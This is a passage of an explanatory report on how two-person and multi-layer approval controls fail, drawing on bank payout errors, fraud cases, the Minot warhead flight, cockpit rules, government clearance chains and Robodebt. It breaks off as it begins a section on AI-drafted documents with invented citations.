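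Citigroup said that its controls would also have stopped any money from leaving the bank. That may well be true, since few banks could send $81 trillion. But the bank should not have needed the first two approvers to stop this payment, because a limit in the software would have blocked it before anyone had to judge it. Such a limit would have been less useful for the Revlon payment, because $900 million is a plausible sum for repaying a large loan.

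### Bithumb's missing approval

Bithumb, South Korea's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, planned to give customers a total of 620,000 won (about $426) in a promotion on 6 February 2026, but credited them with 620,000 bitcoins. That was nearly 3% of all the bitcoins that can ever exist and, according to Insurance Journal's *South Korea Crypto Exchange Bithumb Says System Flaws Led to $40 Billion* (2026), about 15 times as many as the exchange held. The coins were only entries in Bithumb's books, but customers could sell them on the exchange, where the price fell by 17%.

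The Asia Business Daily reports in *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades* that one approval was enough to release Bithumb's payout. The exchange had previously required several. Its chief executive told parliament that the company had left out the multiple-approval step while upgrading its system, according to Financial News' *‘60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal’ Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026). Regulators had inspected Bithumb several times since July 2024 without identifying the weaknesses behind the payout. Kim (2026) reports in *Bithumb ‘ghost coin’ incident happened two more times* that the exchange had also made two earlier mistaken payouts, both very small.

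A second approver would have had a fair chance of noticing that the unit was bitcoin instead of won. A comparison with Bithumb's holdings would have been more reliable, because no exchange can pay out 15 times what it has. Bithumb had a policy of making this comparison, but the check failed, largely because the exchange's balance records were about 24 hours behind.

South Korea's financial regulator then inspected all five of the country's major exchanges. The Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) reports that three of them compared their books with their actual holdings only once a day. None had prepared adequately for an emergency stop to trading, and most had weak controls on risky transactions that staff enter by hand, such as promotional rewards.

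The regulator's remedies combine more human approval with automatic checks. When an employee enters a manual payout, a colleague must cross-check it, and larger payouts need more than one authorisation. Software must block any payout whose unit or quantity differs from the plan. Exchanges must also compare their books with their holdings every five minutes and stop trading automatically if the gap is large.

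By October all five exchanges were reconciling their balances at least every five minutes, and Bithumb every two minutes (임, 2026, *'비트코인 오지급' 막는다…5대 거래소 잔고대사 모두 '5분 이내'로 축소*). The regulator was still preparing sanctions against Bithumb. The exchange has paid users about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) in compensation (Lee, 2026, *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*).

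### Collusion and stolen logins

Nobody at Citibank, Citigroup or Bithumb was apparently trying to steal, but a second approver is also there to stop fraud.

Punjab National Bank, one of India's largest state-owned banks, announced in February 2018 that it had uncovered a fraud of about $1.8 billion at a branch in Mumbai. The estimate later rose above $2 billion. The bank accused a deputy manager, Gokulnath Shetty, and a junior colleague of issuing unauthorised guarantees to companies linked to the jewellers Nirav Modi and Mehul Choksi. The guarantees allowed the companies to borrow from overseas branches of other Indian banks at Punjab National Bank's risk.

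The staff sent the guarantees through SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to send one another instructions. Punjab National Bank had not linked SWIFT to its main accounting system, so the staff could send a guarantee without recording the debt. Indian press reports also described shared passwords, which would let one person act as both maker and checker.

Shetty retired in 2017. When the companies asked for new guarantees the following January, a different official demanded cash as security. The companies replied that they had never needed to provide any, and the bank checked its records and found no trace of the earlier guarantees. The fraud had lasted for years among people who were supposed to check each other, and came to light when someone outside the arrangement handled a routine request. This is a good argument for moving staff between posts and for making them take holidays,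 so that a colleague has to do their work.

An outsider can also defeat the control by stealing logins. In February 2016, hackers used the credentials of Bangladesh's central bank to order transfers of nearly $1 billion from its account in New York. They stole $81 million. Another payment, of $20 million, failed after an intermediary bank queried a misspelling of "foundation".

The way a firm assigns checkers affects how easy it is to collude. Suppose each of three checkers has a 5% chance of being willing to help a dishonest clerk. If she can choose who releases her payment, she needs only one willing checker, and there is a 14% chance that at least one of the three is willing. If the system assigns each payment at random and she has one accomplice, on average two in three of her payments will still go to an honest checker.

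### Do two officials take fewer bribes than one?

In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) tested the four-eyes rule with a bribery game and found that two people were easier to bribe than one. Anti-corruption bodies often recommend the rule on the assumption that two people are harder to bribe.

A participant playing a firm could offer an official a bribe of up to 12 units of experimental money. The experimenter tripled the bribe to reflect the idea that money is worth more to a poorly paid official than to a rich firm. An official who accepted could return the favour, which cost the official 4 units, gave the firm 16 and cost the public 24. The public was four other participants in some sessions and the charity Doctors Without Borders in others. Officials earned more in any single round by keeping the bribe and doing nothing, but the same people played together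 for ten rounds, so an official who returned favours could hope for more bribes.

Some firms faced one official and others faced two who had to decide jointly. If the two disagreed, they saw each other's choices and decided again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute, after which the honest option was chosen by default, so either official could block a corrupt deal. If a lone official goes through with a corrupt deal half of the time, two officials who decide independently should both do so only a quarter of the time.

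In Schikora's experiment, pairs of officials completed more corrupt deals than officials acting alone. In one version, each member of a pair received as much as a lone official would have, so pay does not explain the difference. Schikora attributes it to the pairs' discussions, in which arguments about making money displaced concern for the public. Pairs were also better at working out that returning favours would keep the bribes coming.

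This is a warning that two people who talk to each other are not independent checks. It is weaker evidence about real offices, because an honest official in the game could block a deal but could not report a colleague. The game also had a fixed cost of 4 units instead of a chance of punishment, so it left out the fear of exposure.

Horten reviews three such experiments in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*. Two found more corruption under the four-eyes rule. The third, by Anja Bodenschatz and Bernd Irlenbusch, found less, but it put two people on the side paying the bribe. Pairs offered smaller bribes than individuals when the game was repeated, but not when people played it once. This is encouraging for a company that requires two employees to approve its payments. It does not contradict Schikora's result, which concerns the people taking bribes.

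### Second approval of loans

The best field evidence for a second approver comes from lending. In 2015 Tobias Berg published a study of about 75,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank, where some loans needed approval from the risk management department as well as the loan officer. He compared similar applications on either side of the cutoff for this requirement and estimated that the department's involvement cut defaults by more than half.

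That is a much larger benefit than most experiments on double-checking have found, plausibly because the second person differed from the first in motive as well as in training. Loan officers are often under pressure to lend, while risk managers are not. But a fall in defaults measures only the bad loans the bank avoided. Customers it wrongly rejects never get the chance to repay, so these false alarms are much harder to count.

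Loan officers may also change what they submit to get it past a check. Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl studied roughly 240,000 loan applications at a European bank whose software rated customers and set a minimum score. When a customer fell short, officers often changed the details and re-entered them until the score was high enough. Customers who needed several attempts were more likely to default. The checker here was a computer program, but a person who sees only the final form would be just as easy to mislead.

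Expecting a check can make people more honest if the checker will have another source of information. In a 2010 paper, Andrew Hertzberg, José Liberti and Daniel Paravisini studied a bank that regularly moved its loan officers to new borrowers. They found that officers who expected to hand over a borrower soon wrote more accurate reports, with more bad news. A successor would get to know the borrower and discover any problem the report had left out, which would make the officer look worse than reporting it.

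### Where a second approver helps

The table sets out which problems a maker-checker control is suited to, and what else a firm could do about each.

| Problem | Value of a second approver | Another safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| One employee tries to steal alone | High, if she can't choose the checker or use his login | Assigning checkers at random |
| The entry differs from a correct invoice | Fairly high, if the checker compares them | Having the checker retype the account number |
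| The amount is impossible | Uncertain | An automatic limit |
| Both people misunderstand the software | Low | A warning that shows the total about to leave the bank |
| Both people trust the same false invoice | Low | A call to a telephone number already on file |
| The maker and checker collude | Very low | Rotating staff, and having another department compare the records |

The high ratings in the first two rows rest mostly on reasoning, because banks rarely publish how many wrong entries their checkers reject. Famous failures don't show what share of errors checkers catch, either. If a bank's staff enter 10,000 wrong payments a year, the public might hear the same story about one that got through whether the checkers stopped 9,500 of them or only 500.

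The failures that become public are also unrepresentative. Each one got past every approver, so an unusually large share of them are errors that two people are likely to miss together. A reader who knew only the Revlon case would conclude that approvers almost always share the same false beliefs.

Figures on near misses are little better. Citigroup had 10 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 in 2023, according to an internal report that Gandel and Franklin describe. The count covers only payments that the bank processed for the wrong amount and then recovered, so it leaves out errors that a checker stopped beforehand. American banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so there are no comprehensive public figures for the industry.

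A bank could use records it probably already has to estimate what share of errors its checkers catch. It would divide the number of wrong entries that checkers rejected in a year by that number plus the number of wrong payments discovered later. The estimate would be somewhat too high, because some wrong payments are never discovered, but the bank could still see whether its checkers were catching most errors or hardly any.

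## Why do two-person rules fail in nuclear and aviation work?

The Citibank approvers looked at the payment they got wrong, but checks also fail when reviewers skip them. In August 2007, the US Air Force flew six nuclear warheads across the country by mistake because one crew after another did not inspect what they were handling.

### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

The Air Force was retiring a type of cruise missile. Staff at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota replaced the nuclear warheads with dummies, and B-52 bombers then carried the missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Each bomber carried a pylon of six missiles under each wing. A missile with a warhead looks the same from the outside as one without.

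Major General Douglas Raaberg, who investigated for the Air Force, explains in *Commander Directed Report of Investigation* that the plan for 30 August originally named pylons G2203 and G2377. Someone then replaced G2203 in the plan with a pylon whose parts were due to expire sooner. Staff prepared the replacement and left the warheads in G2203. But the slides that supervisors used in their meetings still listed G2203, and one supervisor copied that number onto the handling section's whiteboard.

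Several people should still have found the warheads before take-off. The table combines Raaberg's account with the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), a review by advisers to the Secretary of Defense.

| Required check, in order | What happened |
|---|---|
| On opening the shelter, the handling team shines a flashlight through a small window in each missile and reads the payload label | G2203 left after about 22 minutes; checking the whole shelter should take about 45 |
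| The tow driver verifies the payload before hooking up the trailer | Neither driver did; one was sure that his pylon was a dummy load |
| The munitions control room looks up the pylon's status before approving the move | The controller did not look it up, and said nobody had trained him to |
| The crew chief at the aircraft verifies the payload | The crew chief accepted the pylons without doing so |
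| The bomber's radar navigator checks all 12 missiles | The navigator checked one missile, on the pylon with the dummies |

The official lists of errors differ slightly. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon, Arlington, Va* (2007) lists five. It leaves out the crew chief but includes, as a separate error, that the tow crew began hooking up the trailer before the shelter inspection had finished.

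A loading crew then spent about seven hours attaching the pylons. They confirmed that every missile was in its safe setting, but their manuals did not require them to check what was inside. The bomber stood at Minot overnight and took off at 8:40 the next morning. It landed at Barksdale at 11:23 and sat there for another nine hours, until a crew followed the procedure and found the warheads. By the U.S. Air Force timeline, that was about 36 hours after the team at Minot opened the shelter.

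At a hearing recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), Raaberg testified that about 25 people had failed to carry out some duty. Another general, Daniel Darnell, said that there was never an unsafe condition, but then agreed that Minot had not posted the extra guards required when nuclear weapons are on a flight line. The pilots did not know what they were carrying. They could not have launched the missiles, but in an emergency they could have dropped them to lighten the plane.

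### Why the later checks added so little

The crew at Barksdale found the warheads by reading the label, which the crews at Minot should have done, so the main problem was that people skipped checks, not that they did them badly.

Suppose each of four crews skips its check on one load in five. If they do so independently, all four skip it on only 1 load in 625. But suppose that after one crew skips the check, the next skips it nine times out of ten, because both believe the load is harmless. All four then skip it on about 1 load in 7, which is only slightly better than the 1 in 5 for a single crew.

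The crews at Minot had the same reason to skip their checks. They all expected dummies, and each received the pylon from colleagues who had raised no objection. One member of the handling team testified that he had not seen a colleague using a flashlight or checklist, so he asked whether G2203 was "good to go" and accepted a yes. Other witnesses contradicted parts of his story, and some said that tow drivers routinely skipped their own check if they had confirmed that the shelter team had done one. In an information cascade, later reviewers follow an opinion that the first reviewers formed from the evidence, but at Minot probably nobody had formed one.

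One person, the head of the maintenance bay, did object. While the team was at the shelters, a supervisor in the handling section phoned her, and she told him that G2203 had not been through her workshop and was not ready. He could not find G2203 on the schedule he checked, but when he called the team, they told him he had the wrong schedule. He then found G2203 on the whiteboard, let the move go ahead and never called her back. He had checked her warning against whiteboard notes that came from the same slides as the mistake. Raaberg had no doubt that she would have stopped the operation if the supervisor had told her what he had found.

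The Defense Science Board found that the procedures had been weakening for years. To save time, crews had started hooking up trailers during the inspection. Staff had once marked dummy loads with placards on several sides and a ring of orange cones, but by 2007 they used only sheets of paper. G2203 had no such sheet, and nobody reacted. Some crews did not think "verify" meant they had to look.

The Air Force had also stopped requiring crews to record serial numbers and sign for bomber weapons at each handover, though it still required this for long-range missile warheads. The board wanted the procedure back. A signature alone might not have helped much, but a person who must record a serial number has a reason to walk up to the missile. Raaberg also proposed a radiation test for every missile leaving the storage area. This would be less vulnerable to a shared mistake, because a detector's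 reading does not depend on the schedule.

### Three kinds of check in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants distinguish peer checking, concurrent verification and independent verification, mainly by when the second person checks the work. Suppose a technician has to close a valve on one of two identical pumps.

In peer checking, a colleague stands beside the worker, and both read the label before the worker touches the valve. *Human Performance Tool Spotlight*, a practitioner's guide, says the purpose is to prevent an error by the worker, who must still check their own work. Peer checking is suited to slips such as reaching for the valve on the wrong pump. The two people talk and agree on what to do, so their judgements are not independent.

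Concurrent verification is more formal. The second person "independently observes and/or confirms" the work (U.S. Department of Energy, 1993). It makes most sense when a mistake would take effect immediately and a later check would be too late, for example if disconnecting the wrong cable would shut down a reactor.

The U.S. Department of Energy (1996) defines independent verification as checking a component's position independently of the work that put it there. The second person usually does this after the technician has left. The check is meant to catch mistakes that do no harm at first, such as leaving a valve closed on a backup pump that nobody needs until an emergency.

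Having the two people work at different times should make them less likely to repeat each other's mistakes, but it cannot prevent an error that takes effect immediately. It also does not help if the written procedure names the wrong valve, because the technician will close that valve and any of the three checks will confirm that he followed the procedure.

The Energy Department warns of "team errors", in which people stop checking a colleague they regard as an expert, hesitate to challenge someone senior, or go along with the work without examining it. The department's 1993 guide recommends training people to avoid undue influence when they do or verify a job. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Performance-Based Operations Assessment Overview* (2014) has assessors look at whether independent verifications are "truly performed independently". The rules at Minot required several independent checks.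 An assessor would have had to watch the crews at work to discover that a tow driver might ask a colleague instead of doing his own check.

### A second person in the cockpit

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain could not break down the door, which was built to keep out hijackers.

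Three days later the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or take equivalent measures. When one pilot goes to the toilet, a flight attendant usually comes in. The attendant can't judge how well the remaining pilot is flying, but can open the door and call for help.

The attendant who joins the remaining pilot in the cockpit also brings new risks. She might distract the pilot, touch a switch by accident or attack him. The cockpit door has to open more often, and the cabin has one attendant fewer. EASA (2015) told airlines to assess any such risks, and a year later it asked the industry for its views. *Summary of survey results on “Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation”* (2016) reports 3,784 responses, 86% of them from individual pilots. To keep pilots from dominating the result,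 the agency also analysed a more balanced set of 268 responses. Of these, 81 judged the measure effective and appropriate, and 165 did not.

A survey of opinions can identify risks but can't measure them, and EASA warned that the respondents might not be representative. It nevertheless relaxed the recommendation in July 2016 and, as the Flight Safety Foundation describes, let each airline decide after assessing its own risks.

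EASA reversed its position again in May 2026. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) restores two people in the cockpit as the preferred arrangement but does not require it, and airlines can opt out if they show that another arrangement is equally safe. The agency now puts more weight on the risk of a pilot falling ill. In 2024 a Lufthansa co-pilot lost consciousness while the captain was out of the cockpit, and for about ten minutes nobody was in control of the aircraft. A flight attendant would probably help more in that situation than against a pilot determined to crash, because the attendant could let the captain back in but might not be able to overpower anyone.

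The new recommendation also tries to limit the risks of having a second person in the cockpit. That person should have more than a year's experience with the airline and be trained for the cockpit, and must not sit in a pilot's seat. Senior attendants should stay in the cabin in case of an emergency there.

EASA says that experience in countries that require two people in the cockpit, including the United States, China and Japan, indicates that the new risks do not outweigh the danger of a pilot being locked out. It gives no figures, and they would be hard to produce. Suppose leaving one pilot alone leads to a crash once in 100 million toilet breaks, and a second person would prevent half of those crashes. The rule would then prevent five crashes per billion breaks. If the second person caused six, the rule would do more harm than good, but an airline could follow it for decades without noticing.

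### Where two-person control appears to have worked

The second pilot is a stronger case than the flight attendant because each pilot can fly the aircraft and recognise the other's mistakes. In June 2025 EASA published a study of whether large airliners could fly with one pilot at the controls for part of the journey. According to African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, the study concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) adds that this conclusion applies to current cockpit designs. The finding is a good reason to keep two pilots for now, but it does not measure how many accidents the second one prevents.

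In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration also withdrew exemptions that had allowed one pilot to fly certain Cessna Citation jets that normally require two (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). The agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the training conditions. Any difference in safety between single pilots and crews on these jets could therefore reflect poor training as well as the lack of a second pilot.

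The best evidence that the two-person rule works for nuclear weapons is that no American weapon is known to have been launched or detonated without authority. The rule exists mainly to stop a lone saboteur or thief, and the Minot incident does not show that it fails at this, because nobody there was trying to steal a warhead. The handling team went into the shelter as a group, and the rule did not stop an honest mistake that they all shared. That mistake also weakened the protection against theft, because missiles believed to be harmless do not get extra guards.

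The absence of unauthorised launches is weaker evidence for the two-person rule than it seems. If such launches happened on average once every 20 years, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 60 years. The armed forces also use coded locks, guards and psychological screening, so nobody can tell how much of the record is due to the second person. Researchers can't compare bases with and without the rule, because no government would let some crew members handle warheads alone. The 2023 review of checking outside healthcare included no studies of nuclear work.

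People skip checks far more often than they lose warheads, so inspections could provide more data. But Minot's bomb wing had passed six nuclear safety and security inspections since 1996, and Raaberg found no clear warning in its record. He noted that most Air Force nuclear units had prepared by the time inspectors arrived, and he suggested inspecting them without notice. The closest thing to a warning came in June 2007, when a two-person crew at Minot failed an unannounced test of how they opened a shelter and checked its missiles. One of them, a sergeant, did the same job on the morning G2203 left its shelter.

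## Who is responsible for a government document that many offices have cleared?

The crews at Minot skipped checks they had been instructed to make on what they were handling. Government offices often approve documents under rules that don't specify what they have to check. This approval, called clearance, is an office's recorded consent to a document before it goes forward.

### One memo at the US State Department

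Suppose a country has held a disputed election, and the US Secretary of State must decide whether to suspend $40 million in aid. The desk officer for that country writes a two-page memo recommending suspension. She is the drafter, which the State Department's *Correspondence Handbook* defines as the person who actually composes the text. Under the department's *Action and Clearance Procedures* (2023), her bureau is the "action office". It decides which other offices must clear the memo, collects their clearances and gets the memo to someone who can make the decision.

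Any office with a "substantial interest" in the decision should clear it. Here, that might include the lawyers, the budget office, the human rights bureau and the people who run the aid programme. Each office normally receives a copy, and one official there writes "ok" beside their name on an attached page. An office that disagrees must explain why. If the two sides can't agree, the matter goes to an official senior to both, who must see the dissent.

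A clearing office may "concur in or dissent from the proposed action". The manual does not require officials to check any facts before writing "ok". If the matter is urgent and already familiar, an official can clear it by telephone without seeing the memo. The action office can record this as "ok-(subs)", meaning agreement with the substance but not the whole text. The manual makes the bureau where an outgoing letter originated responsible for its accuracy, except for diplomatic and ceremonial letters.

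The system encourages each office to read only the part of a memo that concerns it, though nothing in the manual requires this. The budget office will look hardest at the $40 million, and the lawyers at whether the law allows a suspension. If the memo says that observers found fraud at 300 polling stations and the true number was 30, both may assume that somebody else has checked the figure. Twenty people may therefore clear a memo without any of them checking all of it. The State Department's *Foreign Affairs Handbook* (2002) requires drafting and clearing information on all copies of a memo, so a later reader can at least see who cleared it.

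### Why a chain can delay almost everything and check little

In *Implementation* (1973), the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky counted 70 separate agreements needed for a federal programme to create jobs in Oakland, California. If each agreement had an independent 95% chance of being reached, the chance of reaching all 70 would be about 3%. At 99% each, it would be just under 50%.

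The calculation understates the chance of success, because officials who are refused can try again. Suppose each office agrees to 80% of requests and the programme's supporters can ask up to three times, with the same chance of success each time. They have a 99.2% chance of persuading each office and a 57% chance of getting all 70 agreements. They can also settle several points in one bargain, and an office may be more willing to agree once others have. In practice, long chains of approval therefore delay programmes more often than they defeat them.

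Clearance can delay a document without anyone checking its facts. Suppose 20 offices must clear the aid memo, and each has an independent 5% chance of objecting to something that affects its own work. At least one office will object to 64% of such memos. But if only one office reads each paragraph closely and catches 60% of its errors, the other 40% get through, as they would with a single reader. If all 20 offices independently checked the whole memo that well, only about one error in 90 million would survive.

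### The uranium claim in the 2003 State of the Union address

In January 2003 President George W. Bush said in a speech to Congress that, according to the British government, Saddam Hussein had recently tried to get large amounts of uranium from Africa. In March the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that documents describing a sale by Niger were not authentic. In July the White House conceded that the sentence should not have been in the speech. A British inquiry later judged the British claim well founded, because it also rested on other intelligence. But American officials had doubted the story for months, and the CIA had already persuaded the White House to remove it from an earlier speech.

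Bush gave that speech in Cincinnati in October 2002. When the CIA saw a similar claim in a draft, it objected in writing, and its director, George Tenet, telephoned the deputy national security adviser, Stephen Hadley. The White House removed the claim. The CIA then sent a second note explaining that the evidence was weak and that one of the two mines in the story was flooded.

Three months later, speechwriters put a version of the claim into the State of the Union address. The intelligence agencies' joint October estimate on Iraq had repeated the reports about Africa. The State Department's intelligence bureau had called them "highly dubious", but its dissent appeared in a text box about 60 pages from the passage on uranium.

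The Senate Intelligence Committee described in 2004 how the sentence passed review. Tenet received a draft at a meeting the day before the address and gave it unread to an assistant to pass on. Another CIA official discussed the sentence with a White House colleague by telephone, but he was concerned about protecting secret sources. Nobody at the CIA told the White House that the reports might not be credible. Hadley later said he had forgotten the October objections.

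The White House and the CIA had different ideas of what the CIA's clearance meant. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, told reporters that the CIA had "cleared the speech in its entirety". According to Tenet, CIA officials had eventually agreed that the sentence was accurate because the British had said it. "This should not have been the test for clearing a Presidential address," he added. The committee concluded that Tenet should have read the speech and checked it himself.

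The October objection was lost partly because it had succeeded in getting the text it challenged removed. Under the State Department's rules, an unresolved dissent must reach the person who decides. But if the drafter deletes the disputed sentence, no dissent remains to pass on, and the next drafter who has the same idea gets no warning.

### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government approved a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments. The government divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. If a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, averaging made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming. The government demanded money back unless she could show otherwise. A Federal Court judge found in 2021 that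 the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

The Department of Human Services paid the benefits and proposed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in 2023 that several people had found the legal problem.

| Who doubted | What they said | Where the doubt stopped |
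|---|---|---|
| Lawyers at Social Services, 2014 | Averaging might not be consistent with the law | The proposal that went to Cabinet left out averaging and indicated that no new law was needed |
| Terry Carney, a tribunal member, 2017 | Averaging alone could not prove a debt | The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level |
| Clayton Utz, a law firm, 2018 | The use of averaging was unlawful | Social Services left the advice as a draft |

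Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, signed a briefing in February 2015 that mentioned the need for new legislation. The Cabinet proposal a few weeks later indicated that none was needed. The commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask what had changed. He rejected the finding and said he had been entitled to rely on his officials. The commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and said nothing. She had called the omission an oversight.

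Alan Tudge, who became minister for human services in 2016, told the commission he had assumed the scheme was lawful because it had been through Cabinet. But Cabinet had approved a document that left out the lawyers' doubts. Each later approval made the scheme look more thoroughly examined, as in an information cascade, although nobody had resolved those doubts.

The Revlon payment went through because none of its approvers knew about the mistake. In both government cases, experts found the problem early, but their doubts did not get through the clearance chain to the people who decided. The royal commission recommended attaching legal advice to such proposals, which would let ministers read the doubts themselves.

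### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it. He rejected the two usual answers, which are to blame the person at the top or to blame the whole organisation.

Thompson argues in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) that a leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and that the search for others who were at fault often stops there. In July 2003, Tenet publicly accepted responsibility for the CIA's part. He kept his job for another year, and Bush later awarded him the Presidential Medal of Freedom. But blaming only the organisation treats all its members alike, whatever they did, so the lawyers who questioned Robodebt would be as guilty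 as the officials who ignored them.

Thompson instead asks whether each official's act or failure to act helped cause the outcome, and whether the official acted free of ignorance and compulsion. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he accepts fewer excuses than officials usually offer. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails because everyone in the chain could say the same, which would leave nobody responsible. Ignorance is no excuse if the official chose not to know or was negligent. A senior official can be responsible without having foreseen the exact mistake if he should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

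Responsibility is also easier to assign when the failure is described narrowly. No one person can fairly be blamed for the whole American case for war, but Tenet can be held responsible for not reading the draft, and Hadley for forgetting the objection he had received. Even so, Thompson concedes that an organisation can do harm beyond everything its members are individually to blame for.

Bovens, in *The Quest for Responsibility*, later distinguished four ways to address the problem: corporate, hierarchical, collective and individual accountability. Under the corporate model, the organisation answers, as the Australian government did when it refunded the debts and paid compensation at taxpayers' expense. Under the hierarchical model, the person at the top answers for everyone. Under the collective model, any member can be made to answer for the whole organisation, which is simple but unfair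 to a junior clerk.

Under the individual model, people answer for what they did themselves. In 2024 Australia's Public Service Commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times over Robodebt. That was about nine years after Cabinet approved the scheme, and the commissioner had no power to punish those who had already left the public service.

### Responsibility gaps in a chain of decisions

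In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, the logicians Jiang and Naumov (2025) count a person as responsible for a bad outcome only if he could have prevented it whatever the others did. They call it a responsibility gap when nobody could have done so and diffusion when several people could have, though psychologists use "diffusion" in a different sense.

One of their examples is clemency for prisoners on death row. In many American states, the prisoner is spared only if both a clemency board and the governor approve. Suppose the board refuses, and the prisoner later turns out to have been innocent. The governor could not overrule the board, and the board could not have guaranteed the prisoner's life, because the governor might have refused. By this definition, nobody is responsible for the death, and reversing the order of the two decisions would not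 change that.

Both problems arise when every office in a clearance chain has a veto. If a false memo gets through, all twenty offices are responsible, because any of them could have stopped it. If the first office wrongly blocks a good memo, there may be a gap in responsibility, because a later office might have blocked it anyway.

Under the State Department's rules, however, a senior official can overrule an office that objects, so no clearing office can guarantee that a false memo will fail. The official who makes the final decision can. Jiang and Naumov note that having a single decision-maker is the obvious way to avoid both gaps and diffusion.

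But their definition concerns power and leaves out knowledge. The Secretary of State can reject the aid memo but may be unable to tell that 300 polling stations should be 30. A clearing officer who has read the observers' report may know this and still write "ok". Under Thompson's questions, the clearing officer would be at fault, which seems right. The formal definition is more useful for designing a chain than for assigning blame afterwards, though Jiang and Naumov proved that checking a set of decision rules for gaps or diffusion is, in general, computationally very hard.

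### One accountable person or a scapegoat?

Many organisations respond to a failure by making one person accountable for the next document. Whether this is fair depends on what that person can do. The desk officer can reasonably answer for a memo's accuracy if she has time to trace every figure and can hold the memo back until the office that supplied a figure shows where it came from. If she has only an afternoon and no authority over the other offices, she will be blamed for errors she could not have found. A minister who signs dozens of papers a day is in much the same position, although he has the power to change the system.

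It can be fair to hold one person accountable even when others were also at fault. Tenet bore some responsibility because he had known the evidence was weak, had a copy of the draft, and could have asked the White House to remove the sentence, as he had in October. But his admission could not explain why Hadley's office had also lost track of the objection.

Thompson's own remedy is to make named people responsible for the system. After a failure, investigators should separate individual mistakes from faults in how the organisation works. Named overseers should then watch for those faults and correct them or recommend changes. If the same failure happens again, the public will know whom to blame. At the White House, for example, an overseer could have made sure somebody kept a list of claims the CIA had rejected.

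Thompson admits the irony that his solution to too many hands is to add more. Overseers also need to be both independent and well informed, which can conflict because people often learn how an office really works from friends inside it. His examples are inquiries into the September 11 attacks, an oil spill and the financial crisis, which do not test whether overseers prevent failures.

An easier change would be for each official to record what they had checked. An official who writes "Compared the polling figures with the observers' report" can fairly be held responsible for that claim, and if the note is missing, the approver can see that nobody has checked the figures. An official could still write the note without doing the work, but that would be a lie, whereas writing only "ok" commits them to very little.

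### The case for clearance, and the 2025 cuts

Clearance puts a document in front of people who, between them, know more than any single reviewer. The CIA knew about the flooded mine, and the Social Services lawyers knew how Australian law required officials to calculate fortnightly income. A careful generalist would probably have known neither. The documents reached these specialists because their offices had to be involved. Leaving them out would have made the review faster but worse.

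Clearance also has purposes other than catching errors. It can stop an embassy from promising aid in the same week that Washington suspends it. It also lets the offices that must carry out a decision object beforehand, which may make them more willing to accept it. These benefits may justify a chain that catches few factual errors, though the State Department's manual warns that excessive clearances can be as bad as no coordination.

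In 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio began a reorganisation intended partly to reduce the number of clearances a document needs. His deputy, Rigas (2025), told senators in *Reforming the State Department to Compete in the 21st Century* that any decision or statement had to pass through "a dozen or more separate offices" before it reached a senior official. The plan would merge, close or streamline nearly 45% of the department's domestic offices. Fox News (2025) reported that officials wanted to limit each document to 12 clearances, instead of 40 or 50.

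It is unclear from the two descriptions how much the limit would change. If a typical memo already needed about a dozen clearances, a limit of 12 would make little difference. If it needed 50, and offices reviewed it one after another, taking two working days each, the limit would cut the wait from 100 working days to 24. The reduction would be smaller where offices review at the same time.

The effect on accuracy depends on which offices are removed from clearance. Rigas complained that single-issue offices had distorted policy to serve "their parochial interests". If an office read memos only to protect its own programme, removing it would do little harm to fact-checking. But a small specialist office may also be the only one that would recognise a false figure, and the department was losing about 3,000 staff at the same time. Neither Rigas nor the officials who briefed reporters said how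 many errors the offices had caught.

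## How did AI-written documents with invented sources pass several layers of review?

Each office that cleared the aid memo could assume that another office had checked the number of polling stations. Footnotes encourage a similar assumption, because a reader who sees an author, a title and a page number usually supposes that the writer consulted the source. Language models have made that assumption unsafe. A model with no source for a claim can still generate a convincing reference, often under a real author's name. People call such inventions hallucinations.

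The table compares five documents from 2025 and 2026 whose references turned out to be false.

| Document | Who drafted it | Who else handled it first | Who exposed the errors | Evidence of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief in Lacey v. State Farm, April 2025 | An associate at one law firm, partly from a partner's outline at another | A partner at the first firm and an associate at the second | The court official who received it | The partner admitted it |
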